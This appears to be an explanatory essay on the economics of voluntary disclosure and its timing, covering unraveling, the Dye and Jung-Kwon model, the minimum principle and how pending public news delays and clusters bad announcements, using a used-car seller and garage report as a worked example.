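# When to disclose: the timing of voluntary disclosure when nobody else knows when the sender learned

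## Background: when silence gives a sender away and when it does not

Voluntary disclosure theory is the branch of economics about people who have evidence and can choose whether to show it. It developed from about 1980 around sellers and their customers, and companies and their investors. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, add the cases of drug-trial results, students' grades, presidents' tax forms and pleading the Fifth. The early models cover only whether people disclose their evidence, while later ones also cover when they do.

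A man selling a used car may have had a mechanic inspect it, in which case he has a signed report with the garage's telephone number on it. He can show the report to a buyer or keep it to himself, but he cannot rewrite it, because the buyer would ring the garage. In the theory, he is the sender, who may hold evidence and chooses whether and when to show it. The buyer is the receiver, who forms a judgement from what she sees and what she does not see. The report is hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake or alter. The seller wants the buyer's estimate of the car to be as high as possible, and the buyer wants it to be accurate.

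If a buyer knows that the seller of a car has a garage's report on it, she can infer nearly everything in the report from his silence. If he may never have taken the car to the garage, she can infer less, and we can calculate how much less.

### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain why silence can give a sender away. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. A label may be vague, but it must be true. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have got a better price by writing "at least three", and the same goes for any number above zero. Similarly, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume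 the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller's best reply is to state the true number.

In Smith's example, students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only those with 3.8 or more show their grades. The silent students then average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by showing their grades, and once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45. The next round brings it to 2.225. Each round halves the distance to 2.0, so the process never stops at an average above 2.0. This is called unraveling, a term that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labor markets.

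In general, an informed sender discloses whenever his evidence is worth more than the silence value, which is the receiver's estimate of a sender who has disclosed nothing. Every silent sender's evidence is therefore worth at most the silence value. But the silence value is also the average worth of silent senders' evidence, so all of their evidence must be worth exactly that much. This can happen only if the silence value is the lowest possible value.

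Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result without assuming that good evidence comes out and bad evidence stays in. His salesman may make any true statement about his data, however vague. Because he can always report the data in full, whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would, whatever the data are. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Each estimate therefore equals the one the full data would produce, and the salesman's statements reveal everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

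Full disclosure does not depend on competition. Grossman chose to study a monopolist with no repeat customers because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead, and found that even this seller would disclose in full.

### What the argument takes for granted

Full disclosure is rarer than the theorem would suggest, so its premises deserve a close look. The ones that matter most for the timing of disclosure are these:

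- The evidence is hard, and the receiver can check it at no cost.
- Showing it costs the sender nothing.
- The receiver knows that the sender has it.
- The receiver works out what silence implies, and the sender expects her to.
- Both agree on which evidence is better, and the sender always prefers a higher estimate.

Dranove and Jin count eight assumptions in all, several of them about markets: buyers have the same tastes, sellers do not react to one another, and everyone knows how quality varies across sellers. They also collect cases in which one or another fails. Two rival firms may both keep quiet because disclosure would sharpen price competition between them. Patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average when it publishes no scores. (Laboratory tests of whether people read silence correctly come under "What company data and experiments show".)

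Grossman warned that the theorem breaks down when disclosure is costly. With a cost c, the sender discloses only if the value of his evidence exceeds the silence value by at least c. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let T be the lowest value that he discloses. Senders who stay silent then have an average value of T/2. At T the sender gains nothing by disclosing rather than staying silent, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent. This explanation suits trade secrets, but it is less useful for explaining why a company would withhold information that it could release for free and without affecting its future earnings, which is the puzzle that Dye (1985) addressed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*.

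### When the sender may have nothing to show

Milgrom noticed that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not explore the idea. Dye built a model in which the receiver cannot tell whether the sender has evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, and economists usually cite the two papers together.

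The sender now has evidence only with probability p, the informed probability. The receiver knows p but not whether this sender is informed. Whether the sender has evidence does not depend on what the evidence would show, so the expected value of an uninformed sender is the overall average.

The unraveling argument still gets started. Let values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let p be one half. Suppose the receiver at first treats silence as uninformative and values a silent sender at 0.5. Informed senders below 0.5 then stay silent. Once the receiver accounts for this, the value of silence drops to about 0.417, and informed senders between 0.417 and 0.5 disclose. The next correction lowers it to 0.4142, where it stays because the silent group still includes the uninformed senders, whose values average 0.5.

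To find the resting point in general, write v for the value of the evidence, m for its average over all senders, and x for the disclosure threshold, the lowest value at which an informed sender discloses. The silent group consists of all the uninformed and of the informed with v below x. With F(x) for the share of values below x, and A(x) for their average, the silence value is

silence value = [(1 − p)·m + p·F(x)·A(x)] / [(1 − p) + p·F(x)].

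A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet. If he discloses, the receiver values him at x. If he does not, she values him at the silence value. So the equilibrium condition, the point at which neither side has reason to change its behavior, is

x = silence value.

There is a handier way to write this. In any group, the amounts by which some members exceed the average cancel the amounts by which others fall short. Here the average is x. The uninformed exceed it by m − x on average, and each hider falls short of it by x − v. Hence

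(1 − p)·(m − x) = p·E[max(x − v, 0)],

where E stands for the average over all values of v. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, attribute this equation to Jung and Kwon, and read it as a balance between an expected downgrade and an expected upgrade. The left side is what uninformed senders lose because the receiver suspects them, and the right side is what hiders gain by passing for uninformed.

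As x rises from the lowest possible value to m, the left side shrinks to zero while the right side grows from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one threshold. This threshold is below the average, so an informed sender whose evidence is average or better always discloses it.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 1/2 and the average shortfall is x²/2. The condition becomes (1 − p)(1 − 2x) = px². Solving the quadratic, with s for the square root of 1 − p, gives

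x = s / (1 + s).

In this example, s is also the overall probability that the receiver gets no disclosure, and 1 − s is the share of silent senders who are hiding something.

| Informed probability p | Threshold and silence value | Probability of silence | Share of the silent who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
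| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When p = 0.75, the threshold is 1/3. One sender in four is uninformed, and these senders have an average value of 1/2. Another one in four is informed but hides a value below 1/3, and these senders average 1/6. The two groups are the same size, so the average value among silent senders is 1/3, which matches the threshold.

The bottom row shows that even when the receiver is 99 percent sure that the sender has evidence, the worst 9 percent of informed senders can still keep quiet. When the receiver is nearly certain, the threshold shrinks only with the square root of the remaining doubt, so the doubt must fall to about one in ten thousand before the threshold reaches 0.01.

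### The minimum principle

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) also proved that the silence value in this equilibrium is the lowest that any disclosure rule could produce. This result is called the minimum principle. If informed senders followed some other rule, such as hiding everything, hiding only middling values, or hiding the best, a receiver who knew the rule would work out a silence value at least as high.

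The proof uses only the accounting from the last section. Let x* be the equilibrium threshold and, for any disclosure rule, let S be the sum of v − x* over all silent senders, where v is a sender's value. The uninformed contribute (1 − p)(m − x*) to S under every rule. Each informed sender who hides contributes v − x*, which is negative if v is below x* and positive if v is above it. In equilibrium, the informed senders who hide are exactly those with values below x*, so S includes every negative term from the informed and no positive one, and no other rule can make it smaller. S is zero in equilibrium because x* is the average value of the silent group. Under any other rule, S is above zero, so the average value of the silent group is above x*.

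When p = 0.75, as before, the equilibrium silence value is 0.333. If all informed senders disclosed, only the uninformed would be silent and the silence value would be 0.5. It would be 0.35 if senders hid everything below 0.5, and also if they hid only what lay below 0.2. Hiding too much raises the average of the silent group by adding fairly good senders, and hiding too little raises it by removing bad ones.

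The receiver forms the lowest estimate of a silent sender that the facts allow. She cannot assume the worst value, as Grossman's buyers do, because some silent senders have nothing to disclose. When p is 1, there are no such senders, so she assumes the worst value and unraveling returns. Each informed sender chooses between disclosure and silence according to which leads the receiver to value him more highly. Together, these choices make her estimate of silent senders as low as possible, though nobody in the model aims to do this.

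Acharya and colleagues also allow for informed senders who lack discretion, the ability to withhold their news. The news may already be public, or the law may make hiding it too expensive, so the receiver learns it at once and these senders are not part of the silent group. The ratio of informed senders with discretion to uninformed senders then determines the threshold, which falls as the ratio rises.

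### Why nobody can prove that he knows nothing

All of this depends on an asymmetry in what evidence can prove. A mechanic's report proves that a car was inspected, but the seller can produce no document proving that it wasn't. He can say that he never went to the garage, but a seller hiding a bad report can say the same, so the buyer learns nothing from it. In *Not Only What But also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) explicitly assume that an uninformed manager cannot credibly convey that he has received no signal.

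If an uninformed sender could prove his ignorance, he would do so at once, because he is worth m and receives only x when he is silent. Only informed senders would then remain silent, the receiver would know it, and unraveling would be complete. For example, if the buyer could check the appointment book of every garage in the region, a seller whose name was in one would have to show his report.

Sellers with no information lose money because buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers who are hiding bad news. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $4,000 to $14,000, and three in four sellers have had their cars inspected. The average car is worth $9,000, but a buyer who sees no report will offer only about $7,330. A seller whose car was never inspected therefore loses about $1,670 on average. If nine in ten sellers have had an inspection, that average loss rises to about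 $2,600.

Smith thinks the premise fits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trials yield verifiable results at dates that outsiders do not know. He is more doubtful about earnings forecasts, since it is hard to imagine a company with no useful information about its own earnings. When the receiver can be sure that the sender knows something, a cost of disclosure is the more plausible reason for silence.

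### Lying, withholding and delaying

Lying is different from making a vague but true statement or staying silent. Lying means presenting false evidence or making a false statement about it, and models with hard evidence assume it cannot happen. Grossman illustrates the difference with a diamond that weighs one ounce. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce is truthful, and so is one who says nothing, but one who says it weighs two ounces is lying. A law against fraud prohibits only the two-ounce claim. Making the other sellers say more would require a mandatory disclosure law, which Grossman thought unnecessary where disclosure is free and the seller has the facts.

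A sender who has evidence and never shows it withholds for good. Informed senders below the threshold do this in the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, where the sender has only one moment to speak.

A sender delays when he shows his evidence later than he could have. A car seller who gets his report on Monday and shows it on Friday has not lied, and by Friday the buyer has all the facts. But she may have made a decision on Wednesday without them. On Wednesday she could not have told a seller who was delaying from one who would never speak or one who had nothing to show. Even on Friday she may not know that he delayed, because he could have received the report that morning. Only a timestamp, a verifiable record of when the evidence was generated, would show whether he did.

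The one-shot model gives no reason to delay. If the silence value stays constant, a seller who gains by keeping quiet on Monday gains just as much by keeping quiet on Friday. For him to disclose later, something must change, and the simplest candidate is the receiver's suspicion that he is informed. She cannot observe the arrival time, the date at which the sender obtains the evidence, but the longer the car is on sale, the more likely it is that he has been to the garage. The informed probability therefore becomes a function of the date, p(t). As it rises, the threshold falls, and the sender discloses some evidence that was too poor to show at the start.

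## A random date of learning: how long bad news waits

A car seller has left his car with a busy garage. The mechanic will inspect it when he has time and then send the seller a signed report. Buyers know this, but they don't know whether the mechanic has inspected the car, so they grow more suspicious the longer the seller stays silent.

Acharya and colleagues worked out how a sender behaves in this situation. He can disclose at any date but cannot take a disclosure back. His payoff at each date rises with the receiver's estimate, and his total payoff is the sum over all dates, possibly with more weight on some than others. Examples of such senders are a manager whose pay follows the share price and a car seller who may meet a buyer at any hour.

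Their Proposition 5 covers the case in which the probability p(t) that the sender is informed rises over time and nobody expects outside news. The disclosure threshold on each date is the one-shot model's threshold for that date's p(t), so it falls steadily. Each sender discloses as soon as his evidence is at least as good as the silence value.

### Why nobody waits longer than that

If the threshold falls over time, any sender who disclosed earlier had evidence above today's threshold too. Today's silent group is therefore the same as in the one-shot model, regardless of earlier thresholds: uninformed senders and informed senders whose evidence is below today's threshold. The one-shot threshold does fall over time because p(t) rises, so the assumption holds.

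A sender whose evidence is worth more than the silence value discloses at once, because the receiver will then value him at v from then on, whereas the silence value is already lower than v and falling. A sender whose evidence is worth less than the silence value does better by keeping quiet today, and he can still disclose tomorrow. Both can decide by comparing today's values, so a patient sender and an impatient one choose the same date. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, also found that patience does not matter in a model where the facts change, provided that the evidence carries a timestamp.

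Acharya and colleagues use the minimum principle to rule out another equilibrium, in which senders hold back even fairly good evidence because they expect the silence value to rise. Suppose the silence value peaked at some later date. Nobody would have a reason to wait beyond the peak, so the silence value on that date would equal the one-shot value. But the one-shot value is lower on that date than it is today, and by the minimum principle, today's silence value is at least as high as today's one-shot value. The silence value at the peak would therefore be no higher than it is today, so senders would have no reason to wait for it.

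The falling threshold reflects a more general result. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proved that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favorably to every possible message, including silence. In the garage example, the buyer expects the sender to have more evidence simply because time has passed. Rappoport connects the result with the "CSI effect" in criminal trials, where jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

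### The example with numbers

Let values again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the report arrive at a constant rate μ. This means that in any short interval, a seller who has no report yet receives one with probability μ times the length of the interval. The average wait is 1/μ, and the chance that he still has no report at time t is exp(−μt). Hence

p(t) = 1 − exp(−μt).

The one-shot threshold was s/(1 + s), with s for the square root of 1 − p. That square root is now exp(−μt/2), so

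threshold at t = 1 / (1 + exp(μt/2)).

To find out when a report of value v can come out, set the threshold equal to v. This gives exp(μt/2) = (1 − v)/v, and taking logarithms gives

earliest date = (2/μ) · ln((1 − v)/v).

For values of one half or more, this date is zero or negative, so the seller shows the report as soon as he has it. For lower values, he holds the report until that date, or shows it at once if it arrives later.

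Suppose the report takes 10 hours to arrive on average, so μ is 0.1 per hour. A report with a value of 0.4 can come out from about hour 8, one with a value of 0.2 from hour 28, and one with a value of 0.1 from hour 44. Reports on the worst one percent of cars cannot come out before hour 92.

As in the one-shot model, a share s of all sellers are silent, with s² uninformed and s(1 − s) hiding a report. The chance that a seller is silent at time t is therefore exp(−μt/2), and the chance that a silent seller is hiding a report is 1 − exp(−μt/2).

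| Hour | Chance that the seller has the report | Threshold and silence value | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent seller is hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Reports reach sellers at rate μ but reach buyers at rate μ/2. The average time to disclosure is 20 hours, of which 10 are the seller's own delay. Sellers with cars in the better half never delay, so those in the worse half delay by 20 hours on average. Among these sellers, the average delay is less than 3 hours for a car worth 0.4 but 34 hours for a car worth 0.1.

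These dates do not depend on how much money is involved. In an earlier draft, Acharya and colleagues showed that multiplying all values by a constant, or adding a constant to them, changes the threshold in the same way and leaves the disclosure rate unchanged. If cars ranged from $4,000 to $104,000 instead of $4,000 to $14,000, the seller of a car one tenth of the way up the range would still wait until hour 44, because his potential loss from the report and his loss from the buyers' suspicion would both be ten times as large.

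The threshold depends on the shape of the distribution. With values on a bell curve, it is about 0.3 standard deviations below the average when p is 0.5, 0.9 below when p is 0.9, and 1.7 below when p is 0.99. It falls without limit as p approaches 1, because a bell curve has no worst value.

### What the buyers see

Suppose again that the car is worth between $4,000 and $14,000. Buyers start by offering $9,000. If they hear nothing, they offer about $7,780 at hour 10, $6,690 at hour 20 and $5,000 at hour 44. The offer falls gradually because each hour of silence is only slightly bad news.

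At hour 20, the offer is falling by about $98 an hour. In the next hour, a silent seller has a 2.7 percent chance of receiving a report good enough to show at once, which would raise the offer by about $3,650 on average. The expected gain is therefore about $98, which balances the fall. If silence did not lower the offer by this amount, buyers could expect the offer to rise, which would mean they had been offering too little.

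When a seller finally shows a report that he has been holding back, the offer does not fall, because he waits until the silence value, which buyers are already offering, has come down to the value of his report. At hour 20, 46 percent of the reports coming out had been held back in this way. The whole decline happens while the seller is silent, so an observer looking for bad news in sudden drops in the offer would find none. By the same reasoning, Acharya and colleagues predict that when a single company controls its own news, large moves in its share price will more often be upward than downward.

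Senders release held-back news in order, from mild to severe. If many sellers leave their cars with garages at the same time and get their reports early, buyers learn of the slightly disappointing cars on the first day and of the wrecks days later. But the disclosures do not cluster in this example, because a seller who is still silent is as likely to disclose in the fiftieth hour as in the first. Clustering requires something more, such as outside news that affects many senders at once.

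### When the evidence may never arrive

So far the mechanic has been certain to inspect the car eventually. In that case, the sender eventually discloses every report above the lowest possible value, and only delays those that he would have withheld for good in the one-shot model.

Now suppose there is one chance in ten that the garage never inspects the car. The buyer can then never be more than 90 percent sure that a seller has had a report, however long she waits. The threshold stops falling at 0.24, which is the one-shot threshold for p = 0.9, and sellers with reports worth less than that never disclose them. Sellers with reports just above 0.24 also wait longer, because the buyer's suspicion grows more slowly. For example, sellers with a report worth 0.3 disclose it from hour 24 onward instead of from hour 17.

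If the receiver has a one-in-a-hundred doubt that the sender has a report, the 9 percent of reports that stayed hidden in the one-shot model are never disclosed here either. Bad news is therefore only delayed if the receiver can eventually become certain that the sender has it; otherwise, some of it is never disclosed. A deadline by which every car must have been inspected would make her certain, but once most reports have arrived, another hour of waiting makes her only slightly more sure.

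News can also stay hidden because the sender gets only one chance to tell it. *The Kind of Silence* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2022) models companies whose private news arrives at random times between two compulsory reports. Managers must disclose each item promptly or not at all, since they keep no evidence of what they left out. A silent company's value still drifts down while investors suspect it of leaving things out, but its manager cannot wait for the price to fall far enough and then disclose old news. When investors believe the manager discloses everything, silence does not lower the company's value, so the drift comes from suspicion rather than the passage of time.

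### Who gains from the delay

We can see who profits from the seller's freedom to choose when to disclose by comparing it with a rule that sends every report to buyers on arrival. Under that rule, silence would mean only that no report had arrived, so buyers would keep offering $9,000 until one did.

With free timing, the seller of a car worth $5,000 faces an average offer of about $6,680 over the first 44 hours, whether his report arrives early or late in that period. Under the rule, the average offer would be $5,460 if the report arrived at hour 5, but $7,730 if it arrived at hour 30. He gains from free timing if the report arrives before about hour 18, because he can hide the bad news for a long time. If it arrives later he loses, because buyers have until then suspected him of hiding a report he did not have.

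Sellers of good cars lose and gain nothing in return. If a report arrives at hour 20 and shows that a car is worth $14,000, the seller's offers up to then have averaged $7,800 instead of $9,000.

Before anyone knows what the reports will say, these gains and losses cancel on average. At hour 20, 37 percent of sellers are silent and valued at 0.27, and the other 63 percent have shown reports that average 0.63. The average over all sellers is 0.50, which was buyers' initial estimate. This average is the same at every hour. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) give the general reason in *Disclosure and Choice*. If an observer draws correct inferences, the average of her estimates must equal the average of the true values. A sender therefore gains nothing on average from being free to delay if his payoff is linear in the receiver's estimate, meaning that each extra dollar in the estimate is worth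 the same to him.

The sender's choice in advance between free timing and compulsory reporting depends on the curvature of his payoff. Free timing gives the receiver less information, so her estimates are less spread out around the same average. A cautious sender, who minds a fall more than he enjoys an equal rise, would therefore choose free timing. A sender with option-like pay, which rewards high prices without punishing low ones, would prefer compulsory reporting.

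Growing suspicion hurts every silent sender but leaves the average unchanged. Rappoport separates two comparisons that help explain this. If the buyer believes that reports are more common, but the seller's real chance of having one stays the same, the seller does worse on average. If reports really are more common, the seller may still do worse with any given report, but his average need not fall. In the garage example, the buyer's belief about arrival is correct at every hour, so the seller's average stays at one half.

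A sender can even be worse off for having control over disclosure if he also chooses what the evidence will be about. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with two projects. The safe project is always worth 4, while the risky one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The observer cannot see which project the sender picked, and the sender may or may not obtain evidence of the result. If the observer expected the safe project, she would take silence to mean 4. The sender would then do better to pick the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0. The observer anticipates this, so when the chance of evidence is one half or less, the only equilibrium has the sender picking the risky project and earning 3 on average. Without control over disclosure, he would have had no reason to gamble and would have earned 4.

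### If bad news travels faster

The calculations assume that good and bad reports arrive equally fast, which is often doubtful. A mechanic may spot a cracked engine block in a minute but need a day to conclude that a car is sound.

Acharya and colleagues partly relax the assumption. In their one-shot model, informed and uninformed senders may differ in value, as long as the uninformed are worth at least as much on average as those who are free to hide their news. Rappoport's theorem allows some kinds of evidence to become more common faster than others, but it holds fixed the value of a sender with no evidence. If bad reports arrive faster than good ones, that value rises over time, because the sellers still waiting for a report tend to have better cars.

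In the garage example, a seller whose car is worth less than the threshold keeps quiet whether or not he has a report. The silent group therefore consists of everyone below the threshold, plus the uninformed sellers above it. How quickly reports arrive for cars below the threshold doesn't change who is in the group, so it doesn't change the silence value. But as more reports arrive for cars above the threshold, those cars leave the silent group and its average falls.

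The earliest date for a report worth 0.1 depends on how fast reports above 0.1 arrive. If the mechanic spotted every wreck within minutes but other reports still took 10 hours on average, that date would remain hour 44, and the owners of the wrecks would hold their reports for longer. The threshold cannot rise in this example, whatever the arrival rates.

However, the silence value can also stay constant. Suppose the garage writes a report only when it finds a serious fault, and that every such car is worth less than 0.5. No seller ever has a report worth showing, so all of them stay silent and the silence value remains at 0.5 forever. Buyers have no reason to hold silence against a seller who could never have had good news to disclose. The result that silence gets steadily worse therefore depends on good news being possible, so it is poorly suited to alarms, defect reports and other evidence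 that exists only when something is wrong.

### If delay is expensive

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they assume delay costs a company nothing, which may not be true in practice. A company that hides bad news about a project may have to keep investing in it, since stopping would reveal the news. They cite a model by Rajan in which banks can hide bad loans only by lending more to borrowers who have already defaulted. The risk of a lawsuit can also make delay expensive, while a company that wants to keep news from competitors has a reason to wait.

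Suppose instead that hiding a report hurts the seller as much, at every moment, as a drop of 0.05 in the buyers' estimate. He now discloses once the silence value is only 0.05 above the value of his report. Reports worth 0.1 come out from hour 36 instead of hour 44, and reports worth 0.01 from hour 67 instead of hour 92. The buyers' estimate also drops by 0.05 when a seller shows a report he has been hiding, so bad news now causes a visible fall on the day it is released. The smooth decline in the original example therefore depends on there being no penalty for delay.

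If delay is expensive and only bad news can arrive, the order of events can reverse. Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, studied a manager who runs a project of unknown quality and cares about both its profits and the market's opinion of him. In their main case, a bad project produces a loss at some random time, which only the manager sees, and a good project never does. The manager has no hard evidence to show, and the market sees only whether he carries on or quits, so that choice is his signal.

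Carrying on with a bad project loses money, so a manager who gets bad news early quits. Silence is therefore a good sign, and the longer a manager carries on, the more reputation he has to lose by quitting. After a certain date, that reputation is worth more to him than the money he would save, so a manager who gets bad news after that date keeps the project going even though he knows it will lose money. The car seller, in contrast, eventually shows a bad report because his silence loses its value over time.

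Halac and Kremer had in mind banks, which learn most about a loan when the borrower defaults and can cover up the default by extending the loan. They found that the better the market expects a project to be at the outset, the earlier managers start hiding bad news. The overall loss from projects that should have ended is also larger, even though fewer projects are bad. When they assumed instead that managers learn from good news, the manager grew more pessimistic the longer no good news came, and he quit at a random date, later than was efficient.

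## Waiting for outside news, and why bad announcements cluster

So far, buyers have had only one possible source of news about the car. Now suppose a motoring magazine is about to publish a long-term test of the same model. A good verdict will raise buyers' offers for every car of that model, and a bad one will lower them. The verdict is unrelated to whether the garage has finished its inspection. The mechanic's report covers everything that affects this car's worth, including any weakness in the model, so a buyer who has read it can ignore the magazine.

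Acharya and colleagues built their main model around this situation, with a company manager as the sender and public news about the economy or the industry in place of the magazine. They wanted to explain why companies often announce bad news at about the same time, when markets are already falling, while good announcements do not cluster. The model assumes that the arrival of evidence does not depend on the public news. This rules out the explanation that companies learn more in bad times, so any clustering must come from the senders' choices.

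### When the news comes first

Bad public news seems certain to bring out private bad news. If the magazine condemns the model, buyers offer less to silent sellers, and a report that looked embarrassing before the verdict may now be better than buyers assume. The seller is more likely to show any given report after a bad verdict.

However, a bad verdict also means that the reports tend to be worse. Suppose a car's value is Y + Z. The magazine's verdict Y is equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2, and the car's own condition Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the dollars of the earlier examples, values now run from $2,000 to $16,000. The seller has a report with probability 0.75. If the magazine has already appeared, everyone knows Y and only Z is in doubt, so this is the one-shot model again, with a threshold of 1/3 for Z. The threshold for the car's value is 0.133 after a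 bad verdict and 0.533 after a good one. In both cases, informed sellers disclose if their car's Z is above 1/3. They make up two thirds of informed sellers and half of all sellers.

The same holds for any news that shifts all values by an amount a and stretches them by a factor b, so that the value is a + bZ. Averages shift and stretch in the same way, so if z is the threshold for Z alone, the threshold for the value is a + bz. The value exceeds its threshold exactly when Z exceeds z, and the chance of that does not depend on the news. Acharya and colleagues proved that the result also holds when reports arrive at random dates. If the news is out at the start, the chance of a disclosure in any later period is the same whether the news was good or bad.

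The irrelevance result fails if the news changes the chance that a sender is informed, for instance if a bad verdict prompts worried owners to have their cars checked. It can also fail if the news changes the shape of the distribution, as it would if the magazine reported that one car in ten had a fatal defect and the rest were sound.

### The option value of silence

Now suppose a seller gets a report before the magazine appears. He can show it immediately, which is called preemption, or wait for the verdict before deciding. Disclosure cannot be undone, so a seller who shows a report worth 0.45 will get offers of 0.45 from then on, even if the magazine praises the model and buyers would have offered more to a silent seller. If he waits and the magazine condemns the model, he can still show the report and get his 0.45. Waiting therefore gives him a chance of a gain, and his only loss is a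 lower offer until the magazine appears. The expected gain is called the option value of silence.

Let x₀ be the early threshold, the lowest value that an informed sender discloses before the news, and let w be the weight he puts on the time after the news relative to the time before it. If his payoff is proportional to the receiver's estimate, a sender at the threshold is indifferent when

x₀ − silence value before the news = w · E[max(silence value after the news − x₀, 0)].

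The left side is what he gives up by staying silent until the news arrives. The right side is his gain afterwards, averaged over the news that a sender with evidence worth x₀ should expect.

Since good enough news would lift the silence value above x₀, the right side is positive, and the early threshold must be higher than the silence value. The minimum principle gives a second inequality. Senders are now hiding more than they would in the one-shot equilibrium, and any departure from that equilibrium's rule raises the silence value. Hence

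early threshold > silence value before the news > no-news threshold.

When news is due, senders keep more evidence back, and receivers who understand this think a little better of those who are silent.

### The example worked through

To find the early threshold, we need the silence value before and after the magazine appears. For each uninformed seller, whose car is worth 0.5 on average, there are three informed ones. For any x between 0.2 and 0.8, a share x of informed sellers have values below x, and these values contribute (x² − 0.04)/2 to the average over all informed sellers. The silence value before the news is therefore

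B(x) = [0.5 + 3(x² − 0.04)/2] / (1 + 3x) = (0.44 + 1.5x²) / (1 + 3x).

With no news due, the threshold is the x that equals B(x), which is 0.303.

After a good verdict, every car's value is 0.2 + Z, and the sellers who kept quiet have Z below x₀ − 0.2. Writing z for x₀ − 0.2, buyers value a silent seller at

G(x₀) = 0.2 + (0.5 + 1.5z²) / (1 + 3z).

This formula applies as long as no silent seller wants to disclose after a good verdict, which turns out to be the case. A seller at the early threshold learns nothing about the verdict from his own report, because a car worth x₀ is as likely to be an average car of a good model as a better car of a bad one. He therefore puts the chance of a good verdict at one half. If the periods before and after the magazine weigh equally, the condition is

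x₀ − B(x₀) = ½ · [G(x₀) − x₀].

The solution is x₀ = 0.390, with B = 0.308 and G = 0.553. A seller at the threshold who stays silent loses 0.082 in the first period and has an even chance of gaining 0.163 in the second.

After a bad verdict, the threshold is −0.2 + 1/3 = 0.133, the same as if the magazine had come first. Sellers with reports worth between 0.133 and 0.390 had been waiting for good news, and they disclose at once. After a good verdict, buyers offer silent sellers 0.553. The sellers who waited have reports worth at most 0.390, so none of them discloses.

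| | Bad verdict | Good verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seller discloses before the magazine appears | 31% | 61% |
| Chance that he discloses as soon as it appears | 19% | 0% |
| Chance that he discloses at all | 50% | 61% |
| Chance that he discloses if the magazine comes first | 50% | 50% |
| Silence value after the verdict | 0.133 | 0.553 |

When a bad verdict appears, 69 percent of sellers are still silent, and 19 percent of all sellers then disclose. Those who disclose are about 28 percent of the silent sellers and 43 percent of the silent sellers who have a report.

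Half the sellers of a bad model eventually disclose, the same share as if the magazine had published its verdict first, but some of them disclose later and at the same moment. After a good verdict, no more sellers disclose, because those whose reports are worth more than 0.390 already have. About 12 percent of all sellers then regret disclosing, since their reports were worth less than the 0.553 that buyers now offer sellers who stayed silent.

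About two thirds of the reports disclosed after a bad verdict are worth less than 0.308, the offer to silent sellers just before the verdict. Each of these disclosures lowers the offer for the car, which no disclosure did in the original garage example.

The prospect of a verdict reduces early disclosure from 52 percent of sellers to 46 percent, but 55 percent eventually disclose, averaged over the two verdicts. Acharya and colleagues point out that pending news also lowers the initial rate of disclosure and raises the final one when values follow a bell curve.

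These percentages are for a single seller. If buyers could watch a hundred sellers of the same model, they could predict the verdict by counting the reports. That case belongs with the models of several senders.

### How the option depends on the news and on patience

Waiting has no option value if the news is unrelated to the sender's evidence. A magazine article about bicycles cannot raise offers for the car, so the sender has no reason to wait for it. If the magazine can move values by only 0.05 up or down, the early threshold is 0.349, which is 0.018 higher than the 0.331 threshold with no news due. In the main example, the gap is 0.087.

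The gain from waiting also disappears if the news reveals the evidence completely. Suppose the magazine is going to print the exact value of every car. A silent seller will be offered exactly the value in his report, so he gains nothing by waiting and should disclose whenever that value is higher than today's silence value. Acharya and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with values on a bell curve, a 90 percent chance that the manager is informed, and a weight of 30 on the time after the news. As the correlation between news and evidence goes from zero to one, the early threshold rises from the no-news level and then returns to it, so news that is informative but imprecise causes the most delay.

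Patience matters when the sender has outside news to wait for, though it made no difference without such news. The seller's early threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.45 if he cares three times as much about the period after the verdict as about the period before it, and falls to 0.34 if he cares only a third as much. Acharya and colleagues note that a manager who cares less about the share price after the news has less reason to hold his evidence back, although critics often blame short-sighted managers for hiding bad news.

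They also considered managers whose reputation or pay depends on how a company performs relative to its industry. Good industry news makes a result the manager has already disclosed look less impressive, so he may still wish he had kept quiet, and the main conclusions still hold.

### Bad news triggers disclosure and good news slows it

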